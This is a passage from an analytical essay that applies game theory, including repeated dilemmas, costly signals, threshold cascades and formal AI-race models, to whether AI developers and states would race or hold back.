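With four hidden rounds, *δ* must be at least about 0.84, so that payoffs at the time of discovery still count for at least half as much as payoffs today. If a round is a month and *δ* is 0.95, restraint can survive a detection delay of 13 months but not 14. Faster detection makes up for impatience, so inspections that cut the delay from twelve rounds to three would lower the necessary *δ* from 0.94 to 0.79.

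Ivaldi and colleagues get the same formula for firms that can change their prices only every so many periods. They mention that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Bulk buying made each contract worth more and the next one further off, so suppliers were more tempted to undercut each other. Very large training runs, which take months and may decide who leads for a while, could have a similar effect on AI developers.

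Evidence of cheating may also be ambiguous. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues take from earlier economists, a firm sees only its own sales, which may collapse because a competitor has cut its price or because demand has disappeared. If firms never retaliate, they encourage cheating, but if they always retaliate, they sometimes start a price war over bad luck. Their best strategy is to fight a price war for a limited time and then return to high prices. If innocent collapses happen more than half the time, even this strategy fails. An AI developer whose rival suddenly releases a much better model would likewise struggle to tell whether the rival had broken its word or had a good idea.

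A prize that ends the game does more damage. Let *w* be the chance, in each round in which a developer races alone, that it gains a lead it can never lose and gets 4 from then on. If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, restraint requires

*δ*(1 − *w*) ≥ 1/2

If *w* is 0.25, *δ* must be at least two-thirds, but if *w* is above 0.5, no *δ* is high enough, because the threat of a future race would do little to deter a developer that will probably have won by then. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of the same form for markets where one firm may drive out the other by innovating.

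Secrecy and a decisive prize each make the other more damaging to restraint. With four hidden rounds, the condition becomes (*δ*(1 − *w*))⁴ ≥ 1/2. A *w* of 0.1 then requires a *δ* of about 0.93, and if *w* is above roughly 0.16, restraint is impossible. More generally, no amount of patience can sustain restraint if secret racing offers a better than even chance of permanent victory before anyone notices. Whether the leader in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage is disputed. The answer affects the value of racing, and someone who expects such an advantage also has much less reason to expect reciprocity to work.

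Newcomers also weaken restraint. If an outsider enters with probability *μ* in each later round and competes away the gains from cooperation, Ivaldi and colleagues find that cooperation requires *δ* to be at least 1/(2 − *μ*). This threshold is two-thirds when the probability of entry is one-half, and close to 1 when entry is nearly certain. Having more existing competitors has a similar effect in their model, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. With *n* firms, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.83 for six.

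Overall, they consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely", since projects are uncertain, slow and hard to monitor. This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes AI developers will restrain one another without talking. It is weaker evidence against a negotiated slowdown with inspections, because they study coordination without an agreement. They also note that a firm that builds lasting production capacity can present its competitors with a fait accompli, leaving them little choice but to adapt. The effect is weaker where demand is growing or capacity wears out, since firms will soon have to build again. By that reasoning, a data center full of chips that quickly become obsolete is less of a fait accompli than a discovery, which its owner keeps.

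### A known last round

Restraint also breaks down if both developers know exactly when the game will end. In the last round, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both race. In the round before, each knows that the other will race next time whatever happens, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

People in experiments nevertheless often cooperate for much of such a game. To explain this, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that one player thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. Even a small probability of this gives a selfish player a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because racing first would reveal that it is selfish, and both would race from then on. The number of rounds in which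 anyone races then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game.

That limit can be large, however. With the payoffs used here and a 10 percent chance of tit-for-tat, their proof only guarantees that a selfish player will imitate it while more than 122 rounds remain. They say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may continue much closer to the end. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a contest of a dozen rounds.

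Whether players cooperate also depends on what they doubt about each other. Kreps and colleagues considered players who each think there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage. Such players can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may not, since each has to expect the other to cooperate. If everyone knows that one player is selfish, doubts about the other's payoffs are not enough to sustain cooperation, and both race throughout. A developer that convinces everyone it will always put winning first therefore rules out this kind of cooperation.

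Doubt about when the game will end can help in the same way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible after only a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI race will end, which favors restraint. But a developer that comes to believe the end is a few months away has a low *δ* and little reason to keep its side of a bargain.

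### When holding back is a convincing signal

In game theory, a *costly signal* is an act that shows someone's intentions because an insincere actor would lose too much by doing it. Words alone seldom show intentions, since a developer that plans to race while others wait can also say that it wants everyone to slow down.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on this idea and applied it to the Cold War. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state has the payoffs of a trust dilemma, and an untrustworthy one has those of a prisoner's dilemma. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

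An example shows how large the risk has to be. Suppose a developer can pause before the main contest, which lowers its payoff by *k*. Its rival would like mutual restraint but does not trust the developer, so it will hold back only if it sees the pause. A sincere developer has the trust-dilemma payoffs from the fourth matrix above, 5 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, so it gains 4 by winning the rival's trust. An insincere developer has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and would use that trust to race alone, getting 4 instead of 2, so it gains only 2. If both measure payoffs on the same scale, only a sincere developer benefits from pausing when *k* is between 2 and 4, so the rival can tell the two apart. If *k* is below 2, an insincere developer would pause too, and if it is above 4, even a sincere one would not.

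Sometimes no pause can prove that a developer is sincere. If racing alone against a trusting rival were worth 7 instead of 4, the insincere developer would gain 5 from being trusted, and it would give up more to be trusted than the sincere one would. So the more decisive a lead in AI would be, the harder it is to prove good intentions by pausing. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

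The rival also has to see what the company gives up by pausing. A company that stops releasing products while it continues training in secret gives up revenue but not its place in the race. Schelling thought that a threat must apply to visible deeds rather than intentions, and may have to penalize carrying weapons rather than using them. The same seems true of a promise of restraint. A promise not to start training runs above a certain size is easier to check than a promise to be responsible. Schelling's example is an American plan in 1950 to reward European countries for sound policies with more Marshall Plan aid. The plan was implausible because nobody had fixed how much each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have told whether the reward had been paid.

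### Why a rival may draw the opposite conclusion

Schelling argued that a concession brings a party closer to its opponent's position but also changes how firm the opponent thinks it is. The opponent may take the concession for capitulation and doubt any later commitment. He advised having an excuse ready, ideally a reinterpretation of the earlier position that the opponent finds persuasive. A government that has called winning the race essential would find it hard to pause without seeming to have lost its nerve. It could explain the pause more easily by pointing to a new danger that its own tests had found.

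Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) discusses why players try early in a game to gain a reputation for being "tough" or "benevolent". For a developer, these two aims conflict. A reputation for benevolence can persuade a frightened rival to slow down, while a reputation for toughness may discourage a rival that hopes to exploit the developer. A developer that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces cannot tell which reputation to build.

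Rivals may also suspect that a developer that has fallen behind is pausing as a tactic. A developer in third place loses little by pausing and would gain if the leaders followed, since they would stop pulling away, so its pause is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that the developer is sincere, and expects a pause from 80 percent of sincere developers and 60 percent of insincere ones. Seeing a pause then raises the rival's estimate of the chance of sincerity from 50 percent to only 57 percent. A leader gives up more by pausing alone, so its pause is stronger evidence, but if everyone stopped at once, as a leader might propose, the leader would keep its lead.

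Racing is also evidence about a developer's intentions. Kydd argues that trustworthy states may end up in conflict, but that an observer who sees a conflict should still become more convinced that the states involved are untrustworthy. If so, developers who see each other racing should become somewhat less hopeful that everyone privately wants to stop. This counts against restraint, but it is also a reason to think that racing makes a race harder to end.

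In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of work on conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation when they are public, but to conflict when they are private. This suggests that a developer that pauses should do so openly and state its reasons, so that if a rival misreads the pause, both sides can see the mistake.

### Small steps, announced in advance

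In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to begin cooperating, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a deal. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, each step was to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains that the side announces each step beforehand and takes larger ones if the other side reciprocates. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind. President Kennedy knew the book when he made overtures to the Soviet Union in 1963.

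Announcing a step in advance makes it harder to mistake for an accident or a technical failure, and puts the initiator's reputation at stake before the rival responds. Starting small limits what the initiator can lose. *Unilateral initiatives*, an essay on such proposals, distinguishes them from unilateral disarmament, which goes much further. According to the essay, supporters of these initiatives admitted that the steps carried risks but thought the arms build-up more dangerous. They often assumed that mutual fear had made a negotiated agreement impossible, so one side had to go first.

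In a repeated game, a trial pause can be worthwhile even if the rival probably won't follow. Suppose two developers are racing, and one pauses for a round, intending to resume unless the rival has stopped by the start of the next. The developer that pauses loses 2, because it gets 0 that round instead of 2. If the rival does stop, both get 3 instead of 2 in every later round, which is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) to each. So the pause is worthwhile if the probability that the rival will follow is at least 2(1 − *δ*)/*δ*, or about 22 percent when *δ* is 0.9. In the single-round game, where the rival could only be fixed or matching, the probability of a matching rival had to exceed two-thirds.

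The result depends on the developer being able to catch up after a lost round. If one lost round left it behind for good, getting 0 instead of 2 in every round from then on, the rival would have to be about 74 percent likely to follow. Osgood's requirement that steps be reversible is therefore essential to the plan. Delaying a product by a month is probably reversible, but giving away a lead that took years to build may not be.

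Small steps are poor signals, however. In the example above, an insincere developer would fake any pause that reduced its payoff by less than 2, and a step small enough to be safe is probably also small enough to fake. GRIT partly addresses this by adding more and larger steps, so that faking the whole series requires a large sacrifice. An insincere rival can still go along with the small steps and cheat when the stakes are high enough. The first steps are more useful for learning how the rival responds than for proving the initiator's sincerity. A fixed rival ignores them, a matching rival returns them, and a replacing rival speeds up, so the initiator can learn which kind it faces while giving up little.

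Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones. A donor that threatens to cut off all foreign aid may not be believed, because the cut would hurt both sides too much. If it threatens to reduce aid slightly for each small misuse of funds, it can carry out the threat a few times and so make the remaining threats believable. A developer could likewise promise to answer each visible acceleration by a rival with a limited one of its own, which is easier to believe than a promise to abandon all restraint at the first violation.

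### How a practice spreads

Reciprocity and signaling mostly concern pairs of rivals. When there are many rivals, each may decide whether to adopt a practice based on how many others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied such decisions using each person's threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

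Ten hypothetical AI developers are deciding whether to let outsiders test their models before release. Each has a threshold, the number of others that must adopt the practice before it will. The thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 9, so none will go first. But if one of the two developers with a threshold of 1 goes ahead anyway, the other follows, which is enough for the developer with a threshold of 2, and soon all ten have adopted the practice. If the lowest threshold were 3, a single first mover would stay alone, and three developers would have to move together to bring in a fourth. The practice keeps spreading only while the number of adopters is at least as large as the lowest threshold among the remaining developers.

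Granovetter wrote this rule as an equation. If *r*(*t*) is the proportion that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose thresholds are *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

People stop joining when the proportion that has joined equals the proportion willing to join at that level. The outcome can be extremely sensitive to how widely thresholds vary. When Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve around an average of 25, the final number of rioters was about 6 when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and nearly 100 when it was slightly above. We can therefore tell little about whether a practice will spread from knowing that most developers favor it, or how strongly they favor it on average.

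It also matters who moves first. In Granovetter's example, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent is deciding whether to join. If 15 of the 20 people he knows are among the 48, and he gives acquaintances twice the weight of strangers, the weighted share is 52.5 percent and he joins. A leading AI company may likewise pay more attention to its closest competitor than to several small firms. But such ties can also stop a cascade. When simulations added them to the original crowd of 100, varying the number of acquaintances and their weight, the most common result in most settings was a single rioter.

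These models take the thresholds as given, so someone must estimate the thresholds before using the models to predict whether a first mover will succeed. In the simple version, nobody who has joined drops out. But companies can abandon a practice, and if one does, others whose thresholds it had helped to meet may do the same. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding from a similar model was that the same group may have several stable outcomes. For example, participation can be stable when hardly anyone takes part and also when nearly everyone does.

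To spread by thresholds, a practice must also become more attractive as others adopt it. Outside testing could meet this condition if customers and regulators came to expect it. A slowdown is less likely to. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a developer never holds back in a single round however many others do, so there is no threshold at which it would join them. Racing can also spread by thresholds, and a company that speeds up may start a cascade of others doing the same.

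### Slowing down or filling the gap

Whether a rival slows down or speeds up in response to restraint depends on how that restraint changes what the rival gains from racing. The standard terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; published as a journal article in 1985). Two firms' actions are *strategic complements* if more aggressive play by one makes it more profitable for the other to be a little more aggressive too, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes this less profitable.

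Three sets of payoffs for the rival show the difference, each listed in the usual order: the rival races alone, both hold back, both race, and the rival holds back alone.

| Game | Rival's payoffs | Its gain from racing if one races | Its gain from racing if one holds back | Type of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | Fixed |
| Trust dilemma | 3, 5, 1, 0 | 1 | −2 | Matching |
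| Chicken | 4, 3, −1, 0 | −1 | 1 | Replacing |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a rival gains more from racing if the other side races too, so the actions are complements. This effect is large enough to change the rival's choice only in the trust dilemma. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. The actions are substitutes in this game, because a mutual race is worse for the rival than being left behind.

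A rival's belief that a mutual race would be catastrophic can therefore support the case for racing. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that the other driver, seeing this, has to give way. A country that visibly committed itself to racing might hope that its rival would give way too. But Schelling warns that both sides may commit themselves at the same time, and then neither can avoid the crash.

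Ordinary competition between companies often makes their investments substitutes, meaning that when one company invests more, its competitors have less reason to invest. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) shows this for many models in which companies first invest in lower costs or better products and then compete for customers. A company that invests heavily takes customers from its competitors, which makes further investment less worthwhile for them. If it slows down instead, they have more reason to invest. Suppose a competitor has 50 million users and can cut its costs by a dollar per user, which is worth $50 million. If its users rise to 70 million because the other company slowed down, the same cut is worth $70 million.

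However, Athey and Schmutzler note that investments can be complements when firms learn by producing and compete on price, and that in a patent race a firm that is behind may gain more from an innovation than the leader would. With more than two firms, there are also indirect effects. If investments are substitutes and one firm slows down, a second may speed up, which may lead a third to slow down.

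The distinction also affects how much to build in advance. Bulow and colleagues show that when actions are complements, firms have a strategic reason to invest less in fixed costs than they otherwise would, whereas earlier studies had emphasized building excess capacity to keep competitors out. A huge new data center may provoke AI rivals who are moved mainly by fear, but discourage those moved mainly by the prospect of customers. It could therefore provoke a foreign government while discouraging a domestic competitor.

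Rivals can also offset or match only part of a slowdown. Suppose two developers each work at a speed of 8, and one slows to 6. The other might offset half of that cut by speeding up to 9, or match half of it by slowing to 7. Their combined speed falls from 16 to 15 in the first case and to 13 in the second. Someone who worries about the total amount of risky development might therefore accept a rival that partly offsets the slowdown. But if the danger comes from whoever reaches a certain capability first, the faster developer's speed is what matters, and it rises from 8 to 9 in the first case and falls to 7 in the second.

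## Mathematical models of AI races

The payoffs in the games so far were illustrative. Several researchers have built models specifically for AI, in which the payoffs follow from assumptions about how dangerous the technology is, how much faster a careless developer moves, and how much the winner gains. In most of these models, each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, so rivals respond only in the sense that, in equilibrium, each side's choice is the best reply to the one it expects from the other. In a few newer models, rivals watch each other and react.

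### Skill, corner-cutting and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, extended by many later ones, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* (mu) and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works as intended, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

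If *µ* is large, skill usually decides who wins, and teams gain little by cutting corners. If *µ* is close to 0, cutting corners decides who wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

Even the most skilled team may have to reduce safety to stay ahead. Suppose all teams know each other's skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, whereas staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e* to prevent this. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety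 level at 0.6.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how close it is, because they then have less reason to take risks. Having more teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

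In this model, no team can decline to build, and the first powerful AI always arrives. Armstrong and colleagues thus in effect grant that someone else will build it anyway, and their results are about how carefully the winner works. Teams also choose their safety levels once, at the same time. They suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but the model omits those steps. A team therefore cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its corner-cutting, which is probably part of the reason that knowing more about rivals does harm.

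### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Dung co-wrote, drops this restriction. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and pausing to make development safe. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

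Racing makes victory more likely. How much more depends on *σ* (sigma), which measures how far luck can outweigh capability. Suppose *σ* is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time. If *W* is also 1, the payoffs are:

- racing alone: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)
- both pausing: 0.5
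- both racing: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*
- pausing alone: 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*

Three values of *C* produce three different games. The last column applies the earlier test, where *r* is the chance that the rival races if one races, and *q* is the chance that the rival races if one holds back.

| *C* | Racing alone | Both pausing | Both racing | Pausing alone | Game | With *r* = 0.9, pausing wins if *q* is below |
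|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust dilemma | 0.79 |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing dominates | 0.98 |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when *C* reaches about 1.6. When *C* is above about 8.9, pausing is better even against a rival that races, so step 2 of the argument for racing is false. Because losing to the rival is worth 0 here, a threshold of 1.6 means that the drop from subordination to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to subordination. Someone who thinks that living under a rival's dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction is below that threshold and should race. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If luck matters more (*σ* = 0.2), they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

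The leader may also have reason to pause when its rival is certain to race. Suppose one state would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The weaker state then races whatever the leader does, because careful development would leave it almost no chance of winning. If the leader races too, it wins 90 percent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If it pauses, it still wins about 67 percent of the time, and the risk falls to 5 percent. Pausing is worth 0.57 to the leader and racing is worth 0.47, so the leader does better by pausing even though its rival will race anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

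One of the two states in this model always wins, even if both "pause", so the model compares careful development with careless development, not with an indefinite halt. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas *σ* affects only which state builds it first.

The conclusion depends most on *C*, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent risk from surveys of AI researchers. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but *C* is relative to the value of winning, which may be rising too. They also mention that shortly after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for it, with more than $53 billion of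 investment.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for a national race to superintelligence defeats itself. It assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, or to steal its results. A system that could overpower other countries' armies would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. And if they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country too, undermining the democracy the race was meant to defend.

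Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that even far-from-perfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

They also describe a case in which racing is rational. A government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance (*q*) that China will build one if it does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally ruinous. A government concerned only with survival would build. It would hold back if an agreement reduced *q* to below 10 percent, so its decision depends on *q* even though it fears a catastrophe.

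A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates where one game turns into the other. Suppose neither side gains or loses anything if both hold back, and let *d* be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if

(1 − *d*) × value of winning > *d* × cost of doom

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a trust dilemma whenever *d* is above 10 percent. The post points out that the cost of losing to the rival does not appear in this condition, so fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

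Fear of losing still matters, because it raises how much a state must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose *d* is 20 percent, winning is worth 1, doom −9 and losing −1, and each side wins half of all mutual races. Holding back is then better if the rival is at least 44 percent likely to hold back too. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. Two governments could agree that they are in a trust dilemma and still both race, because neither is that confident in the other.

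In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander doubts that there is a decisive prize to win. Edison and Ford got rich, but nobody won electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. He argues that coming first would be decisive only if AI began improving itself so fast that a six-month lead suddenly became impossible to close. Developers would then have no time to correct an AI with dangerous goals, so alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would matter most. He objects to people who dismiss the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology, then refuse any delay by calling the race decisive.

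This is a good objection to people who hold both views, but there are positions in between. Alexander concedes that a lead could decide a badly timed war, and a government might care a great deal about that without expecting an overnight leap. Alexander also wrote before GPT-5 existed, and his skepticism about rapid self-improvement was about the AI methods of that time.

Katja Grace objects to inferring AI developers' incentives from their behavior. She compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The other cities' behavior is no evidence that a city is better off with a horse inside. The analogy is imperfect, because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from whatever is in it, whereas an AI disaster caused by a rival might reach everyone.

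*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two people who make the best argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but once a rival's superintelligence is running, it is too late to build one in retaliation.

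Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the argument into a model. Two states each decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes the whole prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both states suffer ruin, at a cost of *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The payoffs are:

- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

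The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large that loss is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states deploy despite an expected loss, and shows that it grows as *D* grows.

The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if one waits. Suppose the prize is worth 1, ruin is worth −10, deployment costs nothing, and the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Deploying is then worth −4.5, and letting the rival deploy is worth −5. If nobody deploys, there is no ruin, and if that outcome counts as 0, waiting is better when there is more than a 10 percent chance that the rival will wait too. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so a mutual delay should be worth more than 0.

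Tan defends the assumption by saying that once a race is under way, a rival's acceleration is the default and no longer something to deter. This is the strongest form of step 4 in the argument for racing, in which the rival accelerates whatever anyone else does. The model shows that shared danger does not restrain anyone facing such a rival, but it does not show that real rivals behave this way.

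The argument for racing is harder to answer if one side believes it would be more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system would be safe 60 percent of the time and its rival's only 50 percent. Deploying is then worth −3.4, and waiting is better only if the rival is at least 32 percent likely to wait. The worse ruin is, the more this difference in safety favors going first. Anthropic's worry about leaving the lead to the least careful developers is an argument of this kind. But if both sides believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is mistaken, and both have an extra reason to deploy early.

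### Firms that watch each other

Whether a rival's behavior is fixed may depend on what the rival can see. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change, at any moment, how fast their capability advances, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Each sees the other's capability and can react immediately. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. It could then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. A firm that advances at exactly speed *g* is *pacing*.

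The outcome depends on how dangerous a permanent race would be. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger as an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would be as bad for the firms as the actual risk over a permanent race.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing cannot last. A firm that races alone faces the same danger as in a mutual race and earns at least as much, so it can guarantee itself the payoff of racing whatever its rival does.
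- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual racing is not an equilibrium. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

One of their examples is in the middle range. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. One firm is exactly at the safe level and has a small lead. If it races, its expected payoff is 0.345 relative to its initial profits. If it paces, the other firm races until it catches up. The leader's payoff is then 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after that and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival starts pacing too.

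So the leader risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, and pacing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will also slow down is at least 17 percent. A chance this small is enough because the leader gives up little and can start racing again if the rival doesn't slow down, as with a trial pause in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, the leader has to let its rival catch up before it learns whether the rival will slow down.

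In this middle range, a rival that never slows and a rival that starts pacing once it has caught up can have the same profits and face the same dangers. The two cases differ only in what each side expects the other to do, so the leader can't learn which rival it faces by estimating the danger more accurately.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening a permanent race, as with the grim strategy. This is harder if they develop models internally long before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible to rivals, earns profits and creates danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead. Once its rival finds out and races too, both move at full speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead until a disaster happens.

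With the same numbers but a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever capability is above the safe level, pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if it notices after 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if it notices after a full unit. Pacing fails once this lag is longer than about 0.61, when the hidden lead would leave the cheat's profits about 36 percent higher than if its rival had kept level. The parameters are illustrative, so a lag of 0.61 does not correspond to any particular number of months. The lag matters only when the effective hazard is in a middle range. If the hazard is low enough, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag.

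Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as the research organization METR. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raised the risk, but the teams in their older model chose only once, so learning that a rival was close could only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that can react over time can use the same information to check that the rival is keeping to the bargain.

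Even then, better information can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart. If rivals see a stop immediately, and each firm knows that the other is rational, both stop by the point where a firm would not want to continue even if it expected its rival to stand still. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time. The same happens if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, since each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

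### How soon, and how carefully

A payoff table with only two actions can't show differences in when advanced AI arrives and how well its makers can control it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

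Racing labs cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. That rule is close to a pause, since it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. If a common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best one still reduces the risk to 47 percent. All three labs build the technology in each of these cases.

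These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of commercial competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also assumes that safety research continues during a slowdown and that its results protect later systems. Without that assumption, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

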